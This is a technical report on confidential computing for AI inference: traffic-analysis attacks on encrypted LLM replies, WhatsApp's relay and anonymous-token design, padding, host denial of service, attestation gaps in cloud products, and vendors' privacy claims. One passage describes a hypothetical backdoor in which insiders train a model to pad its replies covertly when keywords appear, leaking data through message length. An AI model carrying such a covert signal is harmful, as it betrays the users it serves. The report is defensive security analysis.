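The score combines how many of the target conversations a classifier finds with how many of the conversations it flags are correct. A perfect classifier scores 100%. The best classifier for each model scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models, and above 98% on 12 of those. The paper's text gives 17 as the number above 98%, but its own results don't support that. Sizes alone were usually enough for a high score. Timing alone gave much weaker results for most models, though it reached 85% for one of Microsoft's. The best classifiers scored lowest, between 71% and 84%, on six models: two from Amazon, three from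 Google and Microsoft's small Phi-3.5.

An internet provider looking for one topic would face far more unrelated traffic than this, so McDonald and Bar Or estimated the results for 10,000 unrelated conversations to every one about money laundering. For 17 models, they estimated that a classifier would find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with every alarm correct (100% precision).

That estimate is less certain than it looks. When the classifier has to find half of the target conversations, precision is 100% for eight models and 10.5% for the next four, with nothing in between. A single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated test conversations would produce exactly this drop. So "100%" probably means no false alarms in a few thousand conversations. That sample is too small to rule out several false alarms in every 10,000 conversations, which would easily outnumber the correct alarms.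 McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise a conservative reading.

The test also covered only one topic, and the 100 versions were mostly the same question in different words. The results are strong evidence that encrypted replies to a known question are recognisable, but weaker evidence that someone could pick out every patient with a particular illness from summaries of varied notes. However, the attack improved with more training data, and it would probably also benefit from longer conversations or several conversations by the same person, which the study did not try.

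McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September, and Microsoft in October for the models on its Azure cloud. Some other providers declined, and some never answered. All the measurements predate the fixes.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) have since extended this kind of attack to other targets in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They recorded 60,000 encrypted conversations with ten open-weight models. From the traffic alone, their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. It also sorted prompts into six categories, including summarisation, with 76.7% accuracy. When several AI agents worked together on a task, the researchers could tell from the traffic which of ten types of task it was up to 90.7% of the time. These were laboratory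 conditions, in which the researchers ran the models themselves, used only ten different prompts per category, and gave the classifier a complete list of possible answers. Still, the clinic should assume that an eavesdropper can work out which model it uses, even when the model's name is inside the encrypted request.

### Why a TEE at the far end changes nothing here

The eavesdropper in these studies watches network traffic and needs no access to the server. The TEE's protection ends at its boundary, and the encrypted reply must cross the network to reach the clinic. An ordinary server running the same program would therefore produce the same packet sizes and gaps between packets.

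The cloud provider is even better placed to analyze traffic patterns than someone on the clinic's Wi-Fi, because it handles the packets before the internet has disturbed their timing. On an ordinary server this hardly matters, since the provider could read the memory directly. Once a TEE blocks that access, traffic patterns become one of the provider's main remaining sources of information. The service operator therefore has to protect the sender's identity and the traffic patterns separately.

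### Separating the sender from the request

A protocol called Oblivious HTTP hides the sender by dividing knowledge between two companies. One runs a relay, which learns who is asking but not what they ask. The other runs the service. In WhatsApp's system, the relay belongs to the network company Fastly:

1. The phone prepares an encrypted connection to the TEE and wraps it in a second layer of encryption, which only Meta's gateway can remove.
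2. The phone sends the package to Fastly. Fastly can see the phone's internet address but cannot open either layer.
3. Fastly strips out the address and forwards the package to Meta.
4. Meta's gateway removes the outer layer, checks that the request comes from a genuine user, and chooses a TEE. The gateway has neither the phone's address nor the key to the inner layer.
5. The TEE reads the request and returns the encrypted reply by the same route.

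Users' anonymity depends on Fastly and Meta not colluding. If the companies compared their records, they could match requests by time and size and identify who sent them. Hess and colleagues note that only a contract prevents this, and their review covered neither the contract nor the possibility of collusion. A government with legal power over both companies could obtain both sets of records even if neither company wanted to cooperate. Anonymity also depends on many people using the relay at once. If only one person is using it, anyone who can watch both sides of the relay can tell whose request it is.

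Meta aims to stop an insider who has compromised one machine from sending a chosen person's requests there, a property it calls non-targetability. This is narrower than complete anonymity. The relay hides the user's address while the system picks a machine. Some features then send the encrypted traffic directly through Meta's own network, which can make the address visible to Meta again. For those features, Meta relies on selecting the later connections at random, limiting retries and requiring a minimum number of machines to choose from.

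### Proving membership without giving a name

In step 4, the gateway has to reject strangers and limit each user's request rate without identifying the user. Meta solves this with anonymous credentials, which are tokens that the server can verify as its own but can't link to the users it issued them to.

The simplified protocol in the audit uses points on an elliptic curve. Adding two points or multiplying a point by a number is easy, but recovering that number from the result is infeasible. G is a fixed public point, k is the server's secret number, and Y = k·G is its public key. The function H turns a string into a point.

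1. The phone picks a random string x and a random number r, and sends B = H(x) + r·G. At this stage the server knows the user's identity and can enforce a daily limit.
2. The server returns S = k·B.
3. The phone computes T = S − r·Y. The parts containing r cancel out, which leaves T = k·H(x).
4. Later, the phone sends x and a hash of x and T through the relay.
5. The server computes k·H(x) for itself and accepts the token if the hash matches.

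In the first exchange, r hides x completely, so the server cannot connect the token it receives in step 4 with any particular B. It can still verify the token, because nobody can produce T without help from the holder of k. Phones fetch tokens in advance so that the time of issue does not reveal the time of use. However, several requests can use the same token, and the server can link those requests to one another.

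The mathematics is sound only if the server treats everyone alike, and Hess and colleagues found three ways in which Meta could have avoided doing so. They rated all three medium severity:

- Phones fetched the public key Y from Meta's own server. A malicious insider could have given one person a different key, and any token made with that key would have identified its owner.
- The same trick worked with the key for the outer layer of Oblivious HTTP, which phones also fetched from Meta while logged in.
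- The server could have sent a targeted person a random point instead of k·B. That person's token would later have failed the check, and the failure itself would have identified them.

Meta fixed all three before launch. Phones now fetch the keys from Fastly, which is meant to give everyone the same ones. The server must also prove that it used the secret number behind Y, and the app rejects the token if the proof fails. The first two repairs also rely on Fastly, so they add no new party to trust, but they make its independence from Meta more important.

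Two weaker routes remained at the end of the review. Meta handles traffic through roughly 100 regional sites. An insider could direct all requests from one region to a single data centre, then match the times at which phones fetched tokens with the times at which requests arrived. The insider could also send the target a message that would prompt a request, then watch for that request. The search could be narrowed further with data that Meta collects for other reasons, such as device type, country code and number of messages. Hess and colleagues classed both issues as informational, the lowest level. Meta replied that such timing attacks would be difficult once many people used the service. This is probably right for a service of WhatsApp's size, but an operator with 30 clinics as customers could not make the same claim.

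The clinic also has a billing account. If every request includes an account key, the operator can identify the sender whatever the relay does. To avoid this, the operator would have to sell tokens in bulk and accept them anonymously, and few business contracts work that way.

### Hiding the length of a reply

Programs usually hide length by padding, or adding meaningless data before encryption. Suppose the clinic's replies range up to 4,000 bytes. An observer who learns which of the 4,000 possible lengths a reply has gains up to log₂(4,000), or about 12 bits of information. If the program pads every reply to 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 bytes, the length reveals at most log₂(4) = 2 bits, equivalent to two yes-or-no answers.

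If all lengths up to 4,000 bytes are equally common, this padding increases the average reply from about 2,000 to about 2,690 bytes, or 34%. Padding every reply to 4,000 bytes would eliminate the leak through length but double the traffic.

The limit of 2 bits applies to each reply, so ten replies can reveal up to 20 bits. It also covers only length, not timing. Replies of 520 and 990 bytes are both padded to 1,000 bytes, but a model that writes at a steady speed needs nearly twice as long for the second. To hide this difference, the program would have to hold every reply for a fixed time long enough for the slowest ones. The operator can also work out the approximate length of a padded reply if the billing records list the exact number of tokens.

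Leaking even one bit can be too much if an attacker chooses what it means. Hess and colleagues found that WhatsApp's system did not mask the size of replies. They describe an attack in which Meta insiders train a model to add many invisible characters to its reply whenever a request contains certain keywords. The user would notice nothing, but anyone watching the encrypted traffic would see an unusually long reply. Padding replies to one of four sizes would not reliably prevent this, because the model could add enough characters to reach the largest size.

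They rated the problem low severity because the attack is difficult and does not by itself reveal a name. They recommended padding and a strict maximum length. Meta agreed that the impact was low and left the issue unresolved at the time. Meta does hide traffic sizes elsewhere in the system. According to its white paper, the design prevents Meta from observing how much data passes between the front-end program and the models that classify users' inputs, because the amount might reveal the classification.

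Streaming makes padding harder, because every piece has its own size and time. McDonald and Bar Or measured three partial remedies on GPT-4o-mini, a model that was unusually easy to read and resisted their defences:

| Remedy | How it works | Attack score before | Attack score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batching | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
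| Packet injection | Mixes in fake packets at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% |

OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding, which doesn't change the timing. That may be why the attack still scored above 90%. Batching removed most of the risk for most of the other models in the test, but larger batches don't guarantee protection. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sent nearly 18 tokens at a time, and the classifier could still identify a small share of the target conversations without a false alarm in the test. Packet injection keeps the reply flowing smoothly but typically uses two to three times as much traffic.

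McDonald and Bar Or judge that random padding probably makes the attack impractical with current methods. But *NetEcho* (2025), published a month earlier, found the defences in seven mainstream AI deployments ineffective. Its attack recovered both prompts and replies, with an average success rate of 95%. As Pouryousef and colleagues describe it, the attack probes models in advance and then matches known text to the recorded traffic, so it presumably works best on conversations that resemble the text the attacker has collected. A clinic's notes may be less predictable, but the result is a good reason not to treat random padding as a complete solution.

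The clinic can avoid this leak more easily than most users because a doctor does not need to watch a summary appear word by word. The service can finish the summary, pad it to a fixed size and send it in one block, which removes the timing pattern of the stream. The total time remains visible unless the service also waits for a fixed moment to send the summary. A delay of a few seconds matters little because nobody needs the summary instantly.

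### Where metadata ends and content begins

Padding and relays protect facts about a request, but they assume that its text stays secret inside the TEE, and that assumption can fail too. In *TDXRay* (2026), Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues showed that a malicious host could recover users' prompts from a confidential virtual machine on Intel's TDX by monitoring its memory accesses, even though the memory stayed encrypted. *OTRO* (2026), a paper on defences, puts the similarity between the recovered and original prompts at over 90%. In a notice about the attack, also titled *TDXRay* (2026), Intel says developers can prevent it in the software inside the TEE. Until they do, a relay could still hide which clinic sent the prompt, but not a patient's name in the notes.

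## Why the host can always stop or delay the work

The host can keep the clinic from getting its summary by switching off the virtual machine, which takes none of the skill needed to recover a prompt from memory accesses.

Availability means that a service runs and responds to requests. No TEE can guarantee it, because the host supplies the processor time, memory, network connection and electricity that the TEE runs on. Encryption stops the host from reading the clinic's notes, but it can't make the host run the program that summarises them. Asad and colleagues write that no design can enforce availability against an adversary "who controls the power switch".

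NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* warns that an infrastructure operator can terminate a workload or refuse to schedule it. ANSSI considers this obvious and tells customers to consider it when choosing a cloud provider, whether or not their machines are confidential. *Security Considerations for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, 2025) lists availability first among the things that customers of every public cloud still trust the provider for.

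The hardware can sometimes reveal that the host has not cooperated. Some virtual machines on AMD's chips contain a small security module that runs at a higher privilege level than the operating system. To use the module, the operating system sets a flag and sends the hypervisor a request to run the module, which clears the flag when it finishes. If the hypervisor skips the module, the operating system detects that the flag is still set and retries, but the hypervisor can skip the module every time.

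The integrity checks turn some attacks into outages, because a virtual machine should stop when it detects a swapped memory page. The clinic should prefer an outage, since a dose calculator that stops is safer than one that returns a wrong dose.

### Choosing whom to delay, and when

A complete outage is easy to notice, but a host can also slow service for just one customer, or during one hour of the day, while everybody else gets normal service. It can pick which requests to delay by the sender's address and the time of arrival, without reading them.

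*COoL-TEE* (Bettinger, Rivière and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a host could gain this way. It simulated an online marketplace in which customers compete to discover new items through search engines that run in TEEs. The hosts couldn't read or alter the searches, but hostile hosts delayed replies to honest customers by 50 milliseconds. Every reply was still genuine and correct. With an existing design that picks a search engine at random, the customers these hosts favoured could claim 20% or more on top of their fair share of new items.

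A delay of fifty milliseconds would not matter to the clinic, but a longer one could. An allergy warning with a valid signature does not help the patient if it arrives after the nurse has given the drug.

*COoL-TEE* lets customers tell a busy host from a hostile one. The TEE measures how long each request waited in its queue and reports that time with the reply, and the customer subtracts it from the total time. If a reply takes 400 milliseconds and the request spent 300 of them in the queue, 100 remain unexplained. If another host's replies regularly leave only 40 unexplained, the customer sends more requests there. The favoured customers gained no more than 2% with this method when all the hosts were in one data centre, and 7% when they were spread around the world.

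These results hold only while the honest hosts have enough capacity for the honest customers. In the simulation with eight hosts, they held with up to five hostile hosts. Sending every request to several hosts at once made things worse, presumably because the extra copies used up the honest hosts' capacity.

The TEE also needs a reliable clock to measure its queue, and a host can interfere with that too. *TriHaRd* (2025), a paper on trusted time, explains how. A computer commonly sets its clock by asking a time server and assuming that the request and the reply took equally long to travel. Suppose each takes d seconds, and the host holds the reply for a further D seconds. The server stamps its reply with the time T. The computer measures a round trip of 2d + D and adds half of that to T, which sets its clock to T + d + D/2. The true time is T + d + D, so the clock is D/2 seconds slow. Holding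 one reply for two minutes would put a simple program's clock a minute behind.

AMD's newer chips offer a clock that the hypervisor cannot skew, but it is optional, and the attestation report does not directly show whether it is on. The clinic should use its own clock to decide whether a reply is late.

### When an audit log goes quiet

Suppose the clinic's contract requires an audit service, also in a TEE, that signs a record whenever an engineer changes the system. An empty log one month could mean that nobody changed anything, or that the host paused the audit service during a change or blocked its messages. *Accountability of Things* (2023) makes the same point about smart devices, where a remote logging service cannot detect records that an attacker suppresses before they reach it.

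A customer can reasonably be suspicious of silence but can't learn from it what happened. *TRACES* (Caulfield, Joia Neto and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem for small embedded devices, such as sensors, whose chips have a protected area for security software. A timer, which the ordinary program cannot disable, regularly gives control to the security software. The security software sends a signed log of what the program has been doing, then keeps the program paused until the owner acknowledges the log. An attacker who blocks the log therefore keeps the program paused.

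This works because the security software controls the processor, but on a rented server the host controls it. A cloud service can do part of this by refusing to process a request until a computer outside the host's control has acknowledged a record of it. The host can still stop everything, but it can't make the service process a request without a record. With this design, a failure of the logging system also stops the clinic's summaries.

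Regular messages are a less demanding option. *It Takes Two to #MeToo* (2018) describes a system for handling complaints inside TEEs, in which each TEE signs a routine message every hour. Administrators check that no hour is missing before they renew a TEE's permission to operate, so a missing message can block renewal even if nobody can prove why it is missing.

A log can record everything a virtual machine does and still miss work that the host runs elsewhere. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers a treaty inspector who wants a record of everything a data centre computes. The operator could attest one virtual machine with perfect logging and start a second one with no logging, and neither machine could detect the other. In the paper's example, a data centre has 10,000 graphics processors, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. Diverting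 1% of that capacity gives 10¹⁷ operations a second, enough to reach a proposed treaty limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 116 days. Detecting this would require evidence from outside the TEE, such as measurements of the building's power use.

### New ways to fail

Confidential computing also adds parts that can break by accident. Phala, which rents out confidential virtual machines, documents one such case in *2025-08-29 prod6 attestation generation failure* (2025). On Intel's TDX, a helper service on the same physical machine has to sign each attestation report. At 23:43 UTC on 29 August, this service stopped working on one of Phala's servers after a network-related failure. No alarm went off, and Phala's engineers learned of the problem from a customer 71 minutes later. They restarted the service, and everything was working again by 03:05, after 201 minutes.

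During that time, no confidential virtual machine on the server could get an attestation report, and no new one could launch. A customer who insisted on fresh evidence would have had to stop sending data even to machines that were still running. One incident at one provider is weak evidence of how common such failures are, but it shows that a failure of attestation alone can take a service down.

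An outage of the service that releases keys can also stop the work. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* specifies that if the key service is unavailable, the workload must "fail closed", which means stopping rather than running unprotected. The same should happen if the certificates needed for attestation have expired. The model's owner can also disable the key, and the workload will then fail the next time it starts. The clinic may therefore depend on a company with which it has no contract.

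Failures in ordinary encrypted systems suggest how key access fails in practice. In August 2025, the database company MongoDB switched to new network addresses as planned, and services that accepted connections only from listed addresses rejected connections from the new ones. MongoDB's *Issue with Azure clusters with KeyVault enabled* (2025) reports a disruption of 2 hours and 14 minutes, although the company had announced the change six weeks earlier. Broadcom's *Post-Power Outage* describes encrypted disks that stayed locked after a power cut because their key was unavailable. The virtual machine that managed the system was stored on those disks, so it couldn't start.

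Updates can also stop the work, because a key service will not release the key to software whose new measurement has not been approved. Phala's *Troubleshooting Runbook* lists this among the common causes of failure. In Phala's system, several people may have to sign the approval, and a compulsory waiting period follows. The wait gives others time to object to a malicious version, but it also delays urgent repairs. Withdrawing approval from a compromised version requires the same wait, and nobody can bypass it.

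Postponing updates does not avoid the problem. Phala (2026) scheduled a six-hour maintenance window on 1 April to update the Intel firmware on one server. It explained that verifiers reject reports from outdated firmware and that the server then faces temporary restrictions. On AMD's chips, a firmware update also requires a new certificate, and according to the IETF's wiki, a single global AMD web service supplies all of these certificates. A verifier can keep copies of old certificates but must still obtain the new one.

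Intel describes one remedy, a grace period during which a verifier still accepts recently outdated firmware. This avoids a sudden outage, but it lets patient notes reach machines with a known flaw until the period ends.

Data can also become permanently unavailable. According to ANSSI, either a trusted third party supplies the key for stored data after attestation, or the hardware binds the key to one machine. If the clinic's records are encrypted with a key that only one processor can produce, they are lost when that processor fails, even if the clinic has a backup of the encrypted disk. Hardware failure is an ordinary risk. Phala's status page records one in March 2026 that affected three of its servers. ANSSI expects third-party keys to be more common in the cloud because they let customers move their work between machines.

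### What the extra parts do to downtime

A service with 99.9% availability is down for about 8.8 of the 8,760 hours in a year. Suppose the clinic's summaries need the host, a key service and an attestation verifier, each with 99.9% availability. If they fail independently, all three work together about 0.999³ ≈ 99.7% of the time, so the summaries are unavailable for about 26 hours a year.

| Arrangement | Available | Downtime per year |
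| --- | --- | --- |
| One service | 99.9% | 8.8 hours |
| Host, key service and verifier, all required | 99.7% | 26 hours |
| Two interchangeable hosts, but one key service and one verifier | 99.8% | 17.5 hours |
| Two complete, interchangeable sets of all three | 99.999% | 5 minutes |

A second host removes only the host's share of the downtime. The large gain comes from duplicating the entire chain.

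The last row is also the least reliable, because real failures are often not independent. CipherStash's *Ongoing ZeroKMS availability issues in us-east-1* (2025) reports that the company's key service could not answer requests in one region for about two hours during a wider Amazon outage in October 2025. If the clinic's two sets both depended on that region, they would fail together and the five minutes could become hours. For services that must all work, overlap reduces the total, since three simultaneous failures cause no more downtime than one, and the 26 hours could fall towards 8.8.

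The calculation also assumes that every request needs all three services. If the clinic needs the key service only when a machine starts, a two-hour outage may not affect a machine that runs for months. But a hostile host can restart the machine during the outage, leaving the clinic without service until the key service recovers.

### Which remedies need trust in the provider

Asad and colleagues recommend redundancy, the use of several clouds, and service-level agreements, which are contracts that promise a certain availability.

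Using two machines from the same cloud provider protects the clinic if one machine breaks, but the provider can still stop both. If the machines come from two companies, the clinic does not have to rely on either one to stay available, as long as the other has room for its work. However, the notes are then in two places, and a flaw in either company's set-up could expose them.

The clinic faces a similar choice over who runs its key service. Using the cloud provider's service means trusting the provider with the keys. ANSSI points out that if the clinic uses an outside company instead, a failure of either company or of the link between them stops the whole system. Adding a second outside key service fixes the outage problem but creates another place from which someone could steal the key. The clinic could run its own service if it has staff who can keep it working at night.

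A contract works only if the provider keeps its word or a court enforces it, and compensation comes only after the harm. Average availability is also a poor measure of selective denial, because a provider could meet a 99.9% target and still refuse the clinic's requests for eight hours spread over the busiest nights of the year. The clinic should therefore keep its own record of when it sent each request and when the answer came. The relay from WhatsApp's design would make it harder for a host to single the clinic out, but the relay's operator could then drop the requests itself.

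The clinic can enforce a time limit without trusting anyone else, because its software can use its own clock. If a summary hasn't arrived within two minutes, the software could send the notes to the second provider. After five minutes, it could tell the doctor to read the notes directly, which works only if the clinic has kept its own readable copy.

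## What "the provider cannot access your data" leaves unsaid

The clinic can keep its own copy of the notes in case of an outage, but it can't undo a leak. Companies that sell private AI services therefore tend to lead with a promise about who can read the data. Meta says of Incognito Chat, a private mode for its AI assistant, that "no one, not even Meta, can read your conversations", according to eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private*. In June 2026 Apple began moving some AI requests to Google's machines, and it promises in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that user data "will continue to be protected" there. The Canadian AI company Cohere similarly says in its *Encrypted Vault Overview* that prompts and responses are never readable, "not even to Cohere or the cloud operator".

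A busy buyer could reduce all three to "the provider cannot access your data". That sentence may be true of an administrator today and false of the same company after its next software update. It contains at least five questions:

1. Which provider? The clinic has a contract with a service operator, but a cloud provider, several chip makers and perhaps a relay company also handle its requests.
2. What kind of access? Reading memory from an administrator's account is very different from opening the server or rewriting the program inside the TEE.
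3. Which data? The promise may cover the text of the notes but not their length, the account that sent them, or a search query that the model writes.
4. At what time? A promise about data in use doesn't cover a summary that the service later saves to an ordinary database.
5. Who can check? It could be the clinic, any researcher, an auditor under a non-disclosure agreement, or only the provider.

The second question needs the most unpacking, because confidential computing treats each kind of access differently.

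| Kind of access | Example | Effect of confidential computing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An administrator's login | A curious employee copies a machine's memory | The copy is encrypted |
| Control of the host | An intruder replaces the hypervisor | The hardware keeps the intruder out, if everything inside the TEE is sound |
| Physical possession | Someone opens the server | Chip makers exclude at least the more sophisticated attacks |
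| The power to ship new software | The operator releases a version that copies notes | Attestation can identify the version but does not judge it |
| A court order | A court tells a company to hand over notes | The company can hand over whatever the other kinds of access give it |

### Five cloud offerings in 2025

Many AI services run on rented machines, so an operator's promise depends on what its cloud provider lets customers verify. *SoK*, the 2025 survey by Jana Eisoldt and eight colleagues, examined this for the three largest providers: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. The researchers assumed that the hardware works perfectly and that nothing leaks through side channels, so any remaining need to trust the cloud provider would come from how it had built the product.

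Eisoldt and colleagues grouped their criteria under three headings. Under identity, they asked whether customers can tell their own virtual machine from someone else's, and which hardware key signs the evidence. Under measurements, they asked what is hashed at launch and later, who hashes it, and whether customers can reproduce the result. Under the trusted computing base (TCB), they asked which parts customers can verify, which they must take on trust, and whether they can replace any of them.

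They left out Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, because Amazon acts there as both hardware maker and cloud provider, and Google's Confidential Space, because it used AMD's original SEV, which has no integrity protection. Four virtual machine products and one container product remained. (A container packages a program with the files it needs.)

| Offering | Report straight from the hardware? | Can the customer reproduce the launch measurement? | What the customer has to take on trust | Parties to trust |
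| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Azure virtual machines (AMD) | No, only a stored copy | No | A closed Microsoft layer between the machine and the hardware | AMD, Microsoft |
| Azure containers (AMD) | Yes | No | A closed system that enforces the customer's own rules | AMD, Microsoft |
| AWS virtual machines (AMD) | Yes | Yes, but it covers only the firmware | The operating system, which an Amazon tool modifies before launch | AMD, Amazon |
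| Google virtual machines (AMD) | Yes | No | Closed firmware and an unmeasured operating system | AMD, Google |
| Google virtual machines (Intel) | Yes | No | Closed firmware, which also records the later measurements | Intel, Google |

None of the five let customers attest the whole trusted computing base (TCB). AWS did best on firmware, since Amazon publishes the source code and anyone can rebuild it and compare the hash. But the AWS measurement covers only the firmware. Amazon's tool changes the customer's system image before launch, and the customer can't download the changed version to hash it. Only Google's Intel machines had measurements that distinguished one customer's machine from another's at launch. Without that distinction, a customer might not notice that it was talking to a tampered copy.

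Azure's virtual machines also relied on an old report from the AMD chip. Microsoft's layer requested the report once, at start-up, and stored it. A customer who sent a nonce to Microsoft's verification service got it back in a token signed by Microsoft, not in the report signed by the chip, so the nonce showed only that the token was recent.

Eisoldt and colleagues conclude that these products are, strictly speaking, superfluous, because their whole point is to exclude the infrastructure provider. That is too harsh for most customers. Even a closed firmware image has a hash, so an administrator who swapped the image would change the measurement. The customer therefore has to trust the people who build and release Microsoft's or Google's firmware, but no longer everyone with a login. The gap on AWS is worse because the operating system is not measured, so someone could alter the image before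 launch without leaving a trace in the attestation report.

The conclusion holds where a rule requires that the provider be shut out completely. Gematik, a German body that sets requirements for digital health systems, mandates TEEs for electronic patient records and wants infrastructure providers to be technically unable to reach the keys or profile users. A German clinic that rented one of the five products in early 2025 could not have shown from attestation alone that its provider met this standard.

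### How the provider gets back inside

The cloud provider can return to the trusted computing base (TCB) when a customer relies on its firmware, virtual TPM, verification service or key service, usually for convenience.

The firmware runs first inside the confidential virtual machine and loads the operating system, so a malicious version could load a different operating system. When the provider keeps the firmware's source code secret, the customer can only compare the firmware's measurement with a value the provider publishes. A match shows that the machine started with the provider's official firmware, but the customer must trust the provider about what that firmware does.

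The virtual TPM extends this dependence to everything that starts later. A provider that wrote the virtual TPM could make it sign the hash of the approved kernel while another kernel was running. On Azure, the virtual TPM ran inside the TEE, but in Microsoft's closed-source layer. Amazon's ran outside the TEE, under the hypervisor's control. ANSSI notes that customers could not rely on a virtual TPM run this way even if its source code were public, because they could not verify which code was running.

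A verification service saves customers the tedious work of checking attestation reports. Microsoft's runs in its own Intel SGX enclave, but its code is also closed, so a customer who attests the verifier has to compare its measurement with another value from Microsoft. Customers can avoid this dependence by using a different verifier, but they had no such choice over the firmware.

If the cloud provider's key service holds the key to the clinic's encrypted disk, the provider decides which machine receives it. Some providers let customers supply their own keys, but ANSSI points out that this changes little, since customers must still trust the provider to use them properly. Germany's federal and state data protection authorities set a stricter test in *Confidential Cloud Computing*, a joint resolution of the Datenschutzkonferenz dated 16 June 2025. Under this test, data is secret from the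 cloud provider only if it is always encrypted with a key that the provider can neither learn nor use. The authorities also warn that data may be briefly readable during a switch from one key to another, for instance when it moves from disk to memory.

The clinic might also use the provider's database, login system or monitoring software. According to ANSSI, once such a service processes the data, the TCB is effectively the provider's entire environment, and most of the advantage disappears. ANSSI gives the same warning about ready-made "confidential services" that a provider runs for many customers, because a customer can never meaningfully attest them.

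### What the clouds have changed since

In October 2025, seven months after the survey, ANSSI also concluded that no current cloud offering for confidential virtual machines let customers attest every step of start-up. The technical solutions existed, and customers could already use them on a whole rented server, but this took expert engineers.

The changes since then have been partial. On Google Cloud, the certificate company DigiCert now provides attestation that is independent of Google's own verification, according to InfoQ (2026). This answers the objection that Google verifies its own machines, but it doesn't open Google's firmware to inspection. An outside verifier that can't read the firmware still has to rely on someone else's reference value for it. In the November 2026 Gemini pilot, Google's own service still did the verification.

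Microsoft was developing an open-source version of its Azure layer in 2025 but had not yet put it into these products. Cohere's current documentation shows that a customer's evidence on Azure still begins with Microsoft's layer. Cohere's *Security Model* says that some firmware and virtual devices from cloud platforms remain closed source, and that the amount varies by platform.

The largest change is the platform that Google built with Apple. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), by two Google engineers, presents it as a joint achievement. The platform does go well beyond the five products in the survey, but it runs Apple's service, and a clinic that rents an ordinary confidential virtual machine does not get Apple's terms.

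### Meta's Private Processing

Meta promises in its white paper that sending messages to Private Processing "does not make them available to Meta, WhatsApp, or anyone else". Meta calls this a goal on one page and a guarantee on another.

The provider here is Meta, which owns the machines, runs the service and writes the software. Outside companies have narrower jobs. AMD and NVIDIA make the chips, Fastly gives phones the encryption keys for anonymous routing, an outside relay hides users' internet addresses from Meta, and Cloudflare keeps the public log of approved software. A user who distrusts Meta is relying on these companies and on outside researchers.

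Meta adopts the Consortium's definition, which includes anyone with physical access to the hardware among the people kept out. Later in its paper, Meta concedes that the memory on its NVIDIA chips is unencrypted and that traffic between the chips may offer a way to intercept user data. To prevent this, it relies partly on the high speed of these connections and the lack of commercial equipment that can tap them. These are sensible reasons to think an attack would be difficult, but they don't show that it is impossible.

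The promise covers only requests that go through Private Processing, not everything people type to Meta's AI. The app shows when it uses Private Processing. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a separate setting, Advanced Chat Privacy, that people have to turn on to keep a sensitive chat out of AI features. Meta says the system loses access to the messages when the session ends.

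PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* lists the five kinds of item in the public log. Meta lets outsiders audit the programs, the lists of withdrawn versions, and the identities of authorised machines, but keeps the models and their system prompts private. An open program can therefore follow a prompt that nobody outside has read, though a prompt alone can't send a message anywhere the program does not allow. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) noted in August that Meta's transparency mechanism had faced scrutiny and that questions about verification remained.

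### Apple's service on Google's machines

Until June 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. For the most demanding requests, it now also uses Google Cloud machines with Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics processors. Google owns these machines, helped build the models that run on them, and makes Titan, a security chip that attests to part of the system. "The provider" could therefore mean Apple or Google, which have very different powers.

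In ordinary confidential computing, customers are told they can ignore the host because the hardware keeps it out. Apple does not rely on the hardware alone to guard against Google, and gives side channels as one reason. It counts every component as part of the TCB, including the host's operating system and firmware, and applies its rules on publication and privileged access to all of them. This makes the TCB much larger, which engineers usually avoid, but Google would have to get malicious host software past those rules before it could attack from the host.

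Apple also lists all the Google hardware in the service in a public record that allows no deletions. This should make it harder to add a tampered machine unnoticed. For any component that could leak user data, Apple requires evidence that rests on keys from at least two independent companies, so if Intel's key leaked, a forged Intel report would not be enough on its own.

Apple wrote in the June announcement that the service was "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview, so people whose requests went to Google's machines early on did not yet have all the protections. InfoQ reports that the companies have not disclosed which Google Cloud regions they use, which would be a problem for a clinic that has to keep its notes in one country.

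Outsiders can check different things depending on whether a request runs on Apple's own chips or on Google Cloud. In October 2024, Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced that anyone could use the research environment for the service on Apple's chips, and Sentry's researcher used it to find the start-up flaw. Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2025) records that Ernst & Young also examined the controls over how Apple sets up these servers, but the period it covered ended in July 2025, long before Apple began using Google's machines. As of the June announcement, Apple had only promised checks for the service on Google Cloud. It said it would publish all the programs, supply research tools, open live servers to participants in its bounty programme, and update its security guide later in 2026.

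### Cohere's Model Vault

Cohere launched the encrypted version of Model Vault on 16 September 2026. Each customer gets dedicated machines that run Cohere's models or open ones. A Cohere director told Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, that "no one, including Cohere, the cloud provider or the cluster operator" can see customer data.

Cohere's documentation is more careful than its director. It names the parties the company means to exclude and lists the remaining risks: side channels, attacks that need deep physical access, traffic patterns, and the operator's ability to stop the service. A buyer could answer most of the five questions from this page, which isn't true of most sales material.

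One entry does not fit, however. Cohere lists the cloud provider as a party that customers need not trust. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* shows how the evidence works when the vault runs on AMD processors in Azure:

1. The AMD chip measures Microsoft's layer, which runs the virtual TPM.
2. The virtual TPM records the hashes of the kernel, the start-up files and the kernel's command line.
3. The command line contains the root hash of the disk, so the record covers the disk as well.
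4. The customer's software compares all these values with an approved list.

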